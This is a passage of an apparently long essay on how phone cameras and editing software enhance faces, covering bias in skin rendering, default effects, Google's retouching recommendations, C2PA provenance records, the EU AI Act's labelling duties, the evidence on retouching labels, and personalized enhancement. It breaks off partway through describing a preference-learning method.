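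Developers make some of these judgments on purpose and others without noticing. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems to find out how bias gets into them. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Bias in Computer Systems*, they call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They identified three sources of bias, each of which has a counterpart in photo enhancement:

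| Source | How it gets in | Example in photo enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting bias | From the designers or from society at large | A network trains on stock photos in which retouchers have already lightened the faces |
| Technical bias | From the limits of tools and algorithms | A smoothing filter with a fixed tolerance removes more of a mark on dark skin than on light skin |
| Emergent bias | From use in conditions the designers did not plan for | A company tunes a phone to the taste of one country and then sells it in another |

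These kinds of bias also need different remedies. A better formula can correct technical bias but not a biased training target, because a network that reproduces the target perfectly also reproduces the bias. Emergent bias may appear only after release, so developers have to keep testing.

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) warns that bias can grow when a system updates itself from people's clicks and likes. Suppose an app tries two renderings of each face and keeps the one that gets more likes. If lighter renderings get even slightly more likes, the app will show more of them, and viewers may come to regard them as normal.

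Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias does not cover every value judgment. A filter that smooths every face to the same degree favours nobody, but someone has still decided that pores look bad. A developer who shows that a default treats all groups alike therefore still has to justify the aesthetic judgment behind it.

### Do users approve of a feature if few switch it off?

Samsung defended its beauty setting by saying that customers loved it. A low opt-out rate would be weak evidence for such a claim, because people tend to keep whatever they are given. Sunstein and Thaler cite a study of a company that began enrolling employees in a retirement savings plan automatically. Initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%, and most employees kept the preset contribution rate of 3%, which fewer than 1% of those hired earlier had chosen.

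Car insurance in two US states is a similar example. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and gave drivers no right to sue, and only about 20% of drivers paid extra for the full right. Pennsylvania's default policy included that right, and 75% of drivers kept it.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out default with an opt-in one. The average effect of the default was 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option if it was the default. Effects varied widely and were larger for consumer purchases than for other decisions. Ten of the 58 results were not statistically significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction.

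Suppose that 40% of a camera's users turn skin smoothing on when it is off by default, and that having it on by default raises the share who use it by 27 percentage points, to 67%. Depending on which default it chose, the company could claim either that two thirds of users approve of smoothing or that 60% reject it.

A company can learn more by giving each default to a random half of its users. Assuming that nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, the results would divide users like this:

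- 40% want smoothing and will switch it on themselves.
- 33% don't want it and will switch it off themselves.
- 27% keep whatever the phone comes with.

The opt-out rate alone can't separate people who want smoothing from people who just leave the setting as it is.

### How strong are default effects really?

Default effects may be weaker than 27 points, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find large effects. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 results on nudges, which are changes to how options are presented that leave people free to choose, found an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for selective publication and got 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, their estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range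 of 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found average effects near zero for nudges in general, but they named defaults as an exception, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues. The check for missing studies by Jachimowicz and colleagues suggested that, if anything, the literature lacked studies with large effects. This is weak support, because they advise caution about the check when results vary this much.

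Other researchers dispute the corrections. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the Replication Index blog, points out that the near-zero averages depend on an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Under that assumption, the shortage of negative results in journals implies that many went unpublished. If most nudges work a little and a few work well, far fewer results may be missing. The post's own method gives an average effect of 0.37 for nudges that worked in the expected direction, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60.

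Newer experiments don't settle the matter. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) found weak or no default effects among 1,072 people, but their choices about work and health were hypothetical.

A weaker default effect would make opt-out rates better evidence of approval. If the default added only 5 points in the smoothing example, 45% of users would keep smoothing on, so the company could no longer report a majority in favour. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper, reports that nudges work better on people who already wanted the option, so some of the people who keep a default probably like it.

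All this assumes that people know there is an enhancement to switch off. Sunstein and Thaler think that a low opt-out rate supports, but does not prove, the claim that a default helps people. But they were writing about employees who find out that they have joined a savings plan. Phone owners get no comparable notice of what a filter has changed in their photos. If users don't know about a filter, leaving it on is no evidence that they approve of it.

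### People read defaults as recommendations

In 2006, McKenzie and colleagues found that people treat a default as a hint about what its designers recommend. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports successfully repeating three of their studies with 602 Americans. Participants used the default for organ donation or a retirement plan to infer what policymakers would choose for themselves and what policymakers thought others should do. Not enrolling people by default seemed closer to having no default than enrolling them did.

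If the same is true of cameras, a beauty filter that is off by default is not completely neutral, but it implies less about the user's face than one that is on. This fits Google's finding that some people took a preset filter as criticism. Companies would then have another reason to distrust their opt-out figures, since a user may keep the filter on only because she thinks the experts believe she needs it.

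### Four grounds for a default

Developers can defend a default by appealing to the scene, to what most people like, to the user's welfare, or to the user's informed choice.

**Fidelity to the scene** is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can measure someone's skin and compare it with the photo. The same standard applies to everyone in the picture, whoever owns the phone, and it protects viewers who rely on the photo, such as the customers of someone who sells skincare. The main objection is that fidelity rarely picks out a single rendering, since it can mean matching either the measured colours or what the eye saw. A face in front of a window, for example, could reasonably have several levels of brightness. But fidelity still rules out many edits, such as slimming the jaw.

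**Majority preference** has practical appeal. Most people take photos to enjoy them, and if one setting has to serve millions of users, the most popular one will disappoint the fewest. Sunstein and Thaler accept the majority's choice as a rule of thumb when planners can't measure welfare directly, but they warn that this rule can be circular. If people prefer what they are used to, a developer who follows the majority may just be copying an earlier default.

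In a survey about how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying on the road, the answers depended heavily on whether researchers began with £25 or £75. For one level of risk, people who started at £25 would pay at most £149, while people who started at £75 would pay at least £232. The starting position of a slider for skin brightness could influence people's choices in the same way. Developers can check by starting half their testers with a light version of a face and half with a dark one. If both halves choose similar brightness, the starting point did not create the preference.

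Judging a default by **the user's welfare** means counting how much each person gains or loses, which a majority vote ignores. Suppose 90 users out of 100 like a default slightly and gain one point of satisfaction each, while ten hate what it does to their skin and lose 15 points each. The default wins the vote by 90 to 10, but total satisfaction falls by 60 points.

It is hard to measure whether a default enhancement improves people's welfare, especially when the evidence on hidden filters is so limited. Companies also have an interest in concluding that it does, because flattering photos help sell phones. Sunstein and Thaler accept that planners make mistakes and give in to pressure, which is one reason they insist on an opt-out.

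Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, argues that a weak nudge is harder to justify than a strong one, because its benefits are smaller while some objections to it, such as a lack of transparency, remain just as strong. A hidden filter that makes people only slightly happier has the same problem. Dung mainly discusses nudges by governments, which leave the final decision to the person. A hidden filter is in one way worse, because it alters the photo before the person can decide.

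**The user's own informed choice** is the best justification for an enhancement when people differ and know what they want. Sunstein and Thaler give the example of hotels, most of which let guests choose between smoking and non-smoking rooms but not between mattresses. Guests disagree strongly about smoke, while one mattress is good enough for nearly everyone. Similarly, people are more likely to disagree about removing freckles than about removing noise from a blank wall, so there is a stronger case for letting the user decide about freckles.

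The objection to asking owners to choose is that choosing takes effort and knowledge. Few people could say which tone curve they want, and Sunstein and Thaler point out that forcing a choice on people who would rather not make one is also paternalistic. Even when the owner does choose, the developer still doesn't know what the other people in the picture want. She may be entitled to smooth her own face, but her friend may not want the same.

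### When a popular taste comes from colourism

Colourism is prejudice in favour of lighter skin, including among people of the same ethnic group. Where lighter skin brings better treatment, people may come to want it in their own photos. A developer who lightens faces because most users like it is catering to a preference that the prejudice helped to create.

Philosophers discuss a related problem, adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to their circumstances. In a footnote that refers to Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, Sunstein and Thaler note, without taking sides, the view that respecting a choice does not necessarily promote autonomy when the choice results from unjust conditions. The comparison is imperfect, because the fox in the fable stops wanting grapes that he can't reach, whereas a person who wants lighter skin still wants something that others reward.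 But in both cases, the preference is less reliable evidence of what is good for the person than it would be in fairer conditions.

A critic could reply that overriding people's taste is paternalistic. A designer who decides that women in another country only think they want lighter skin is claiming to know them better than they know themselves. Other tastes have social causes too, including many white people's liking for a tan. If developers discounted every taste with a social cause, they could take hardly any tastes into account.

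As with Samsung's beauty filter, this is a good reason to offer a lightening tool but a poor reason to turn it on for everyone. Leaving it off doesn't override anyone's taste, because people who want lighter skin usually know it and can look for the tool. People who don't want it may never find out that their phone has lightened them. If the tool is off by default, some users who would have enjoyed it will never try it, but that seems a smaller loss than having your skin colour changed without being asked.

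Colourism also differs from a taste for deep blue skies because it can hurt people. If phones lighten faces by default, people with dark skin will see fewer pictures of skin like their own. They may also reasonably take the default as a recommendation of lighter skin.

It is unclear whether most users want lightening, since observers in the experiments on preferred skin colour did not choose one light shade for everyone.

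### Three cases

The four grounds agree about lifting a backlit face, but not about lightening skin or removing freckles:

| Ground | Lifting a backlit face | Lightening well-exposed skin | Removing freckles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | For, up to the skin's real lightness | Against | Against |
| Majority preference | For | Varies between groups, and the evidence is mixed | Possibly for, since many people find even skin attractive |
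| Welfare | For, because people can see who is in the picture | Unclear, with a risk of insult | Unclear, especially if the person doesn't know |
| Informed choice | For, with a way to keep a silhouette | Only if the person asks | Only if the person asks |

Even for the backlit face, the agreement has a limit. If the light on a face is a quarter as strong as the light on the background, a face that reflects 9% of the light looks nearly black in the photo, like a surface that reflects 2.25%. Brightening it fourfold, or by two stops, restores it to 9%. Two more stops would take it to 36%, the value of the much lighter face in the exposure example. The software performs the same operation throughout, but past 9% it is changing the person's skin colour rather than correcting the light. The camera can only estimate where that point is, so developers need to test the estimate on people whose skin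 reflectance they have measured.

Beyond that point, the enhancement is lightening skin, and a developer can defend it mainly on the grounds that most people prefer it. Fidelity matters more here. The phone's owner may like the lighter version, but other people in the picture have not agreed to it, and viewers will assume that it shows their real skin.

Freckle removal is more personal. Mel Wells was upset to lose her freckles, while someone else may cover hers with make-up every morning. A default based on what the majority prefers would suit only one of them. Informed choice is therefore the strongest ground for removing freckles, and it supports keeping the tool off by default.

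Photos taken in dim light are a harder case, because noise reduction can also remove freckles. For these photos, the argument that someone had to choose a default is a fair defence of some smoothing, but only as much as the noise requires.

### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't judge whether a default is justified unless they know what it aims for. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend in public. The test works for companies too. A phone maker could readily announce that it brightens backlit faces, but it would probably be less willing to announce that it lightens dark skin by six L* units because a panel liked the result.

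General promises of beautiful and authentic skin tones are not enough. A useful statement would include the following:

- **The target.** For example, a maker might aim to keep skin within three L* units of its measured lightness under even light, and to raise its chroma by 10%. It should also say which of the four grounds it relies on.
- **The raters.** Readers need to know how many there were, where they lived, their ages and skin tones, and what question they answered. They also need to know whether the raters judged their own faces or strangers', and what happened when they disagreed.
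- **The test results.** These should give the change in L*, a* and b* for each range of skin tones, with plus and minus signs, and keep well-lit and badly lit photos separate.
- **The use of the setting.** The company should report how many people keep a feature when it starts on and how many turn it on when it starts off.

The breakdown by skin tone is essential because a camera that lightens dark skin by six units and darkens light skin by the same amount could have an average change of zero.

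Companies can publish a table of colour changes without revealing the code that produced them. They may object that rivals would copy their tuning, but rivals can already buy the phone and measure its pictures. Academic researchers have published much of this information about their own training targets, including the instruction to make photos look like postcards.

Some AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Its 2025 versions distinguish rules that users can't change from defaults that they can, and call for models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. An image editor that did so would not treat a request for a new background as permission to lighten someone's face. However, those versions set no standard for skin colour, texture or face shape in edited pictures, so a tester could not use them to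 decide whether a given change is too large.

A short, more specific rule might require an editor to leave skin colour, permanent marks and face shape alone unless the user asks for a change, and to keep the average colour difference (ΔE) in areas outside the request to no more than 2. Testers could check this with the method from the cosmetic surgery study. Most edits in that study would have failed before the researcher pasted the original pixels back.

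## How can users be shown what was changed?

Companies can publish their targets, but few people will read them before taking a selfie. Developers can also disclose changes in the camera app, in a record attached to the photo, or in a visible label. Notices in the app mainly reach the photographer, while records and labels can also reach people who see the photo later. Records can hold a lot of detail, but those on recent Pixel phones contain very little about ordinary processing. Labels on retouched adverts don't seem to protect body image, though they can give viewers information they couldn't get from the image alone.

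### Google's recommendations for face retouching

In 2020, Google used its research on selfies to write recommendations for designers. The first recommendation was to leave face retouching off until the user turns it on, so that the app doesn't imply that the user's face needs adjusting. Google did this from the Pixel 4a onwards. In its announcement, Google added that when retouching is off, "it should stay off". Leaving retouching off by default doesn't help if a fault turns the filter on anyway, as may have happened on TikTok in 2021.

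Another recommendation is to use neutral names and icons, since words such as "beautification", "enhancement" and "slimming" suggest that something is wrong with how the user looks. Google renamed its own feature "Face retouching" and replaced the sparkles on its icon with an editing pen. It also recommended describing the strength with numbers or plain words such as "low" and "high". Samsung's "Beauty level 8" used a number, but the word "beauty" still implied a judgment. A neutral name can also be too vague. MobileSyrup reports that the 2020 Pixels described the feature as adjusting "skin texture, under-eye tone and eye brightness", which is more useful than "retouching" because users can tell which parts of the face will change.

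Google also wanted apps to show clearly when retouching is on, both in the live view and after the user takes the picture. Its example is a small pill-shaped label above the selfie. Such a notice helps people who forgot retouching was on or never knew, and who might otherwise be upset when they see their unretouched face elsewhere.

A label doesn't show how much the face has changed, so Google recommended letting users compare still pictures on one screen after taking them. This would make subtle smoothing easier to spot, but the app would have to keep or recreate a version without retouching.

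The last recommendation was to explain retouching and its possible effects on wellbeing, either in the camera app or through a "Learn more" link. This is probably the weakest of the five, because people who don't suspect a filter have little reason to open a help page. Google's two announcements don't report any test of whether the recommendations help users notice retouching or feel better.

Newer products follow the same ideas unevenly. The names of the Pixel 11's Camera Looks, such as Velvet and Editorial, aren't critical of anyone's face, but users can't tell from them what will happen to their skin. Apple lets iPhone 18 Pro owners undo a style after taking a picture, so they can compare the two versions. YouTube, which Google owns, has a setting called "enhance visual quality" that is on unless the creator opts out. Its processing can smooth a face, although it isn't a face filter.

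The main gap in Google's recommendations is that they cover retouching that users can switch on, but not the exposure, tone mapping and noise reduction applied to every photo. In the Korean selfie study, phones still seemed to lighten skin with the retouching settings off. A user who sees "Face retouching: off" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the software has not altered her face.

### How a photo can carry a signed record

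People who receive a photo never see the camera app's notices, but a provenance record can travel with the file. The best-known standard for such records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA has more than 500 members, according to its 2026 guide, *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials*.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the parts of a record. In outline, they work like this:

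1. The camera or editing app writes a set of statements, called assertions, about how it made or changed the picture.
2. One assertion contains a hash, a short code calculated from the picture's data. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash.
3. The app lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret digital key.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the picture or the record since the signing, the check fails.

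A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that it still matches the picture, but not that the record is accurate or complete. A camera could brighten a face, leave that edit out of the record and still produce a valid signature.

The standard does have terms for the kinds of processing that affect portraits. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, defines these among others:

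| Term for the action | What it covers | Possible example in a portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | Noise reduction, sharpening and similar changes that C2PA treats as non-editorial | Skin that loses texture in dim light |
| Adjusted colour | Changes to tone, saturation and so on | A warmer or lighter face |
| Filtered | Changes made with filters or styles | Deliberate skin smoothing |
| Edited | General editorial changes | A slimmer jaw |

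The first and third examples differ in the purpose of the software, but may look identical in the photo. A viewer who wants to know how much texture is missing therefore also needs a measure of the adjustment's strength, which apps can supply. For example, a sample record in Bray (2025), slides from a photo metadata conference, lists separate adjustments made in Adobe's Lightroom, including an exposure value of 60 and a sharpness value of 52.

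Apps can also record where they changed a picture. For a change to one part, such as a face, C2PA recommends giving the area as a rectangle, circle or polygon, which other software can then outline on the screen. The record can include a small copy of the earlier version, so viewers could compare the two, as Google recommended for camera apps.

Most of this detail is optional. An app can mark its list of actions as complete, but if it doesn't, C2PA allows readers to assume there were other changes.

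### What a Pixel 10 records

The Pixel 10, from 2025, was the first phone line to attach Content Credentials to every photo from its built-in camera app, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). Bray notes that users can't turn this off.

The record includes a category for the source of the picture. For an ordinary photo, the category is "computational capture", which IPTC, a standards body for news media, introduced in 2024. IPTC (2024) defines it as the capture of several frames that the device automatically merges using signal processing or non-generative AI. The definition explicitly includes high dynamic range processing, which usually involves tone mapping.

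The record therefore identifies ordinary processing only by category. Two portraits could both count as computational captures even if the software barely changed one face but brightened the other by a full stop and blurred its pores. A viewer couldn't tell from the category how much either face had been changed.

There is a reasonable case for recording so little, because the phone makes the photo by calculation and there is no finished earlier picture to list changes against. But Google could still record some of the choices in custom fields, which C2PA allows. These could give the strength of the noise reduction or the number of stops by which the software brightened the face relative to the background.

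Edits made after a photo is taken get more attention. If a JPEG already has a record, Google Photos adds to it when someone edits the picture, with or without AI. If it has no record, Google Photos creates one only for AI edits. So if someone lightens a face without AI in an old photo that has no record, the edit goes unrecorded, although the result may mislead viewers just as much as an AI edit.

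Viewers also have to look for the record, which Google Photos shows in a photo's "About" panel. The source category isn't in the ordinary photo metadata that older software reads. The system's security is also a concern. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) argues that C2PA should not yet be relied on for journalism or legal evidence. Security matters less to someone who only wonders whether a friend's phone smoothed her skin, though she would learn little from the record anyway.

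### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to put machine-readable marks on images that AI has generated or manipulated, and to provide a way to detect the marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain when this applies. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller firms).

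The marking duty has two exceptions that matter for photo enhancement. It does not apply to AI that assists with standard editing, or to AI that does not substantially alter the picture or its meaning. The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line, which fit common portrait changes roughly as follows:

| Change to a portrait | Closest example in the guidelines | Does it need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
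| Reducing noise | Noise reduction for clarity | No |
| Removing red-eye | Removal of red-eye from flash | No |
| Brightening a backlit face | Lightening or darkening | No, unless extreme enough to change the meaning |
| Lightening a person's skin | Altering a person's skin colour | Yes |
| Slimming a body | Altering a person's body shape | Yes |
| Slimming a jaw | Substantial facial modification | Probably, if the change is clear |
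| Smoothing skin or removing freckles | Minor cosmetic edits, or substantial facial modification | Unclear |

The Commission does not mention skin smoothing by name, but light smoothing probably counts as one of the "non-substantive edits for cosmetic and technical purposes" that it exempts. Smoothing that removes every line from an older person's face is harder to fit into that category. The guidelines require a case-by-case assessment and aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

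Lightening a picture is also hard to distinguish from altering skin colour. In the earlier example of a backlit face, the first two stops of brightening look like standard editing and the next two look like a change of skin colour. If a camera's estimate of the light is wrong, it could alter skin colour without anyone intending it.

The technology matters too, because the duty covers only AI systems. A neural network that lightens skin could need a mark, but a fixed formula probably wouldn't, even if the person in the photo ended up looking the same.

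A mark also contains less information than a full Content Credential can. Providers may use C2PA records to comply, but they don't have to keep a history of what the software changed. Someone who checks a marked portrait may learn only that AI manipulated it. Because sharpening and noise reduction are exempt, processing like YouTube's 2025 experiment, as the company described it, would probably not need a mark at all.

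### When viewers must see a label

The AI Act requires a visible label only in narrower cases. Under Article 50(4), people who use AI professionally, but not private users, must disclose deep fakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that falsely appear authentic. The Commission says cosmetic adjustments may be too minor to turn a picture into a deep fake, depending on the context.

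The rules for advertising are stricter. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is an AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it is. A skincare seller whose phone smooths her face may be in a similar position. A picture can be a deep fake even if nobody intended to deceive, but it is unclear whether the law would hold someone responsible for a filter she didn't know about.

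Since July 2022, Norway has required advertisers, including influencers who post paid advertising, to add a standard label when retouching has changed the shape, size or skin of a person's body, whatever technology was used. Because the rule covers skin, it can apply to smoothing that might need no mark under Article 50. It does not cover private photos. Advertisers could also break the rule unknowingly if a hidden default setting on their camera retouches the picture.

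Israel's 2012 law requires labels on retouched images and bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*. The paper compares such measures with warning labels on cigarettes. Labels of this kind are meant to protect viewers' health, so it makes sense to test whether they do.

### Do labels protect body image?

The evidence suggests that disclaimers don't protect viewers' body image. In a typical experiment, researchers show women fashion adverts with or without a disclaimer and then ask how satisfied they are with their bodies. Results have varied between studies, but Danthinne and colleagues' *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), a systematic review and meta-analysis, found no good evidence of a benefit.

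In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eye movements of 60 women as they looked at magazine adverts. The women were in three groups, which saw either no label, a general warning, or a warning that named particular body parts. Women in both label groups looked at the label area significantly more often and for longer than those who saw no label, so the labels don't fail simply because nobody reads them.

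The specific warning may even have encouraged the comparison it was meant to prevent. Bury and colleagues report that individual recordings showed women's attention moving from the label to the body part it named. The recordings alone are weak evidence, and the groups did not differ in how much they looked at any part of the body. But with about 20 women per group, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

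Knowing that a picture was altered doesn't necessarily stop people from comparing themselves with it, and it didn't in Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's experiment with the face-slimming filter.

*Digital Media Use and Youth Body Image* (2026), a more recent research summary, rates body-positive content above disclaimers for improving young people's body image. It also describes a classroom programme on digital media for girls aged 12 and 13. Participants were more satisfied with their bodies than other girls, both one week and eight weeks later. A programme takes much more time and effort than reading a line of text on a photo, so it isn't surprising that it can do more.

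These results don't settle whether camera apps should show notices, because the label experiments mostly tested pictures of models, which viewers couldn't change. Someone who learns that her own phone is smoothing her skin can turn the feature off, so researchers would need to test that kind of notice separately, for example in the trial of hidden filters proposed earlier.

### Labels as honest information

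A label can also be worthwhile because it is true and useful, even if it makes nobody feel better. It can help a customer judge a skincare advert or a phone's owner decide whether to keep a filter. Mel Wells wanted to know why her freckles had gone, which was reasonable whether or not the answer would help her self-esteem.

Viewers often can't tell from a picture what was changed. *Altered Images* describes an experiment in which people looked at photos edited to whiten teeth and remove spots and wrinkles. More than half failed to notice that the photo had been altered, and many of those who did notice could not identify what had changed. People who believed that such manipulation is common were no better at finding it, so general scepticism is a poor substitute for information about a particular picture.

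To test whether labels show people what was changed, researchers could give them labelled and unlabelled photos, ask what had changed and count the correct answers. A label that read "edited" would probably do badly, because people couldn't tell from it whether the background had been cropped or a face reshaped. A label that read "skin smoothed, face shape unchanged" should do better.

The two purposes can conflict. If the recordings from Bury and colleagues reflect a general effect, the most informative label may also draw the most attention to the body. A camera app, unlike an advertising poster, can reduce this problem by showing a short notice first and giving the details when the user taps it.

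### The cost of labelling everything

Since nearly every phone photo has gone through automatic enhancement, a rule to label every enhanced photo would put a label on nearly all of them. Suppose that a website has 1,000 portraits. A phone has adjusted the tones in all of them, and an app has also reshaped the face in 50. These are the results of three labelling rules:

| Rule | Photos with a label | Reshaped faces among them | Reshaped faces among the rest |
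|---|---|---|---|
| Label every enhanced photo | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | No other photos |
| Label every reshaped face | 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 |
| Label reshaped faces, but only half the apps comply | 25 | 25 (100%) | 25 of 975 (2.6%) |

Under the first rule, the label doesn't help a viewer judge whether a face has been reshaped, because the chance is 5% with or without the label. People would probably also stop reading a notice that appears on everything.

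The second rule is much more informative, but it works only if everyone follows it. In the third row, 25 reshaped faces have no label, and viewers may take them for unaltered. Lynch and Hanna call this the "implied truth effect" and cite research showing that when only AI-made content is labeled, people wrongly assume that unlabeled content isn't AI-made. This is why Google attaches records to all Pixel 10 photos and wants people to distinguish pictures that have proof of how they were made from pictures that don't.

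Records on every photo distract viewers little because they stay hidden until someone opens them. But they can reduce the privacy of the people in the photos. A record that an app has removed blemishes reveals that there were blemishes, and a small copy of the earlier version would show them. C2PA lets software redact assertions, and the presence of personal information is one of the accepted reasons. Google also signs each Pixel photo with a different certificate, so that nobody can use the signatures to link one person's pictures. Redaction protects the person in the photo but may hide exactly what the viewer wanted to know.

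Combining the two would avoid most of these drawbacks. Each file could carry a detailed record, while visible notices appeared only for changes to a person's skin colour, lasting marks or shape. Someone would still have to decide how much smoothing or lightening should trigger a notice. If the threshold is too low, the notice will appear on almost every portrait, and if it is too high, a phone could remove someone's freckles without telling her.

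## Can enhancement be fitted to each person?

Camera software can partly fit enhancement to each person, most simply by letting people pick a look. It can also learn from photos a person has edited, or from their choices between versions of a picture. But in a 2026 test on portraits, learning one person's taste added very little to knowing what people like in general. A harder problem is that the person who sets up the camera often isn't the person in the picture.

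### Why one setting can't suit everyone

When Apple developed the Photographic Styles for the iPhone 16, released in 2024, its staff talked to people who take photos and people who appear in them. In PetaPixel's *How Apple’s Next-Gen Photographic Styles Transform iPhone Photography*, Pamela Chen, Apple's chief aesthetics scientist for camera and photos, says that even two people with exactly the same skin tone can have "genuinely different preferred renderings of themselves". According to Chen, these preferences depend not only on skin colour and where people live, but also on where and when they grew up, their mood that day and the situation.

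Chen gave no sample size or figures, and Apple uses the feature to sell phones. Her account is still compatible with the laboratory experiments on preferred skin colour. Groups of observers largely agreed with each other in those experiments, but the results were averages, and two groups can have the same average even if the people within each group disagree.

Suppose that 60 of a camera's 100 users want their skin's lightness raised by 4 L* units and 40 want no change. Raising it by the mean, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 units, would be 1.6 too little for the 60 and 2.4 too much for the 40, although errors this small are hard to see. If the 60 wanted 10 units instead, the mean would be 6, which is 4 too little for them and 6 too much for the others.

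Offering both settings, 0 and +4, would suit all 100 people if each got the right one. But if software assigned the settings and got 40% of them wrong, the average error would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units, the same as if everyone got +4. In this example, personalization therefore reduces the average error only if the software gets fewer than 40% of the settings wrong.

### Choosing a look

The iPhone 16 has six styles for skin undertones, the pinkish or golden tints that can differ between people with equally light skin: Cool Rose, Neutral, Rose Gold, Gold, Amber and Standard. Users can adjust a style's tone and colour on a control pad and its strength with a slider. In September 2025, Apple added a style called Bright, which "brightens skin tones" and makes the whole picture more vivid, according to Christoffel in *iOS 26 will give iPhone 16 owners a new camera capability*. Some of the 60 users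 in the example might choose it. Christoffel had tried the earlier styles and gone back to the default.

The iPhone 18 Pro also has a soft skin option. Bhutani compares it to a beauty filter and doesn't much like it, but found a weak setting can clear up blemishes well.

On the Pixel 11, the standard look has four versions. Bhutani describes Original as Google's usual processing, Natural as less sharpened, Shadows as higher in contrast and Vanilla as warmer. Users can adjust the contrast, tone and colour balance of any Camera Look and save the result as their default. Google built the feature on Real Tone so that a dramatic style for landscapes doesn't distort skin colour.

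Samsung puts some of its controls in a separate app, Camera Assistant, including Photo softening, which reduces the sharpness of pictures. Roepel (2026), in *Your Samsung Galaxy Phone Can Make Your Photos Look More Natural*, notes that the app may not be installed by default, and that some users think it should be. If it isn't, an owner who thinks her skin looks too harsh in photos would have to suspect that processing is the cause, learn that the app exists and install it.

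Choosing a look from a menu takes little time, and people can do it without giving the company any data about their faces. However, they have to know what they like. Chen found that mood and situation also matter, and a single saved look can't change with them.

### Learning from faces and photos

Google's Frequent Faces feature learns about the people a phone's owner photographs most. The owner only has to turn it on and keep taking pictures. The feature originally recommended better shots of those people. According to Google, from the Pixel 6 onwards it can also help the camera show their skin tones more accurately. 9to5Google's *Google details more ways the Pixel 6 and 6 Pro cameras* reports that it learns to set a better white balance for them.

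Earlier photos of a person could help because one photo rarely contains enough information to separate skin colour from the colour of the light. Suppose a camera has photographed the same woman under many lights and estimates that her skin has a b* of about 18. If a new picture gives 26, the extra 8 units of yellow probably come from the light. Google hasn't said whether Frequent Faces works this way. If the earlier estimates were consistently too yellow, a system that did would repeat the error.

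Frequent Faces is designed for accuracy, so it doesn't learn how the woman would like to look. Software needs examples of a person's choices to learn their taste. *RefRetouch* (2026) describes a network that infers a user's retouching style from a few reference pictures without further training.

Qian (2026) studied how consistent such choices are in *Where Does Personalization Reside in Photo Editing?*, using 3,193 photos that one professional edited in Lightroom. Even one person's taste didn't reduce to a fixed setting, since differences between shoots accounted for 36% of the variation in exposure. A network trained on the photographer's history was off by an average of 0.18 stops on new photos from familiar shoots and 0.59 stops on new shoots.

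A few edits from the current shoot helped. One of Qian's methods corrects the network's prediction like this:

new setting = predicted setting + w × median correction

w = k / (k + κ)

- **k** is the number of photos from the shoot that the photographer has already edited.
- **The median correction** is the middle value of the differences between the photographer's settings and the network's predictions for those photos.
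- **κ** is larger when corrections vary a lot within a shoot and smaller when they differ mainly between shoots.

Suppose the photographer made four pictures brighter than the network predicted, by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 stops. The median is 0.7. If κ is 4, then w is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, and the software makes the remaining pictures 0.35 stops brighter than the network predicted. The weight w grows with the number of edits, so after 16 edits with the same median it would be 0.8 and the extra brightening would be 0.56 stops.

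With this method, the average error on new shoots fell from 0.59 to 0.47 stops after four edits and 0.45 after 16. More complicated networks did no better. But a lower error didn't reliably mean a better picture. In a small blind comparison, the photographer's favorite version was the one closest to their own settings in only 18.4% of cases.

The study covers one professional, who edits pictures for a living. Most phone owners have no such history to learn from.

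### Learning from a few choices

People who never edit photos can still say which of two versions they prefer. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PALATE*, a paper from the photo app company Meitu, describe a method that learns from such choices. It leaves the retouching software unchanged and learns only which of its results to show each user:

1. The user sees three retouched versions of the same portrait and ranks them.
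2. Software splits the ranking into pairs. If the order is A, B, C, the user preferred A to B, A to C and B to C.
3. The software tries the user in each of five taste groups and keeps the group that best fits the choices.
4. It adjusts 128 numbers that describe how this user differs from the group.
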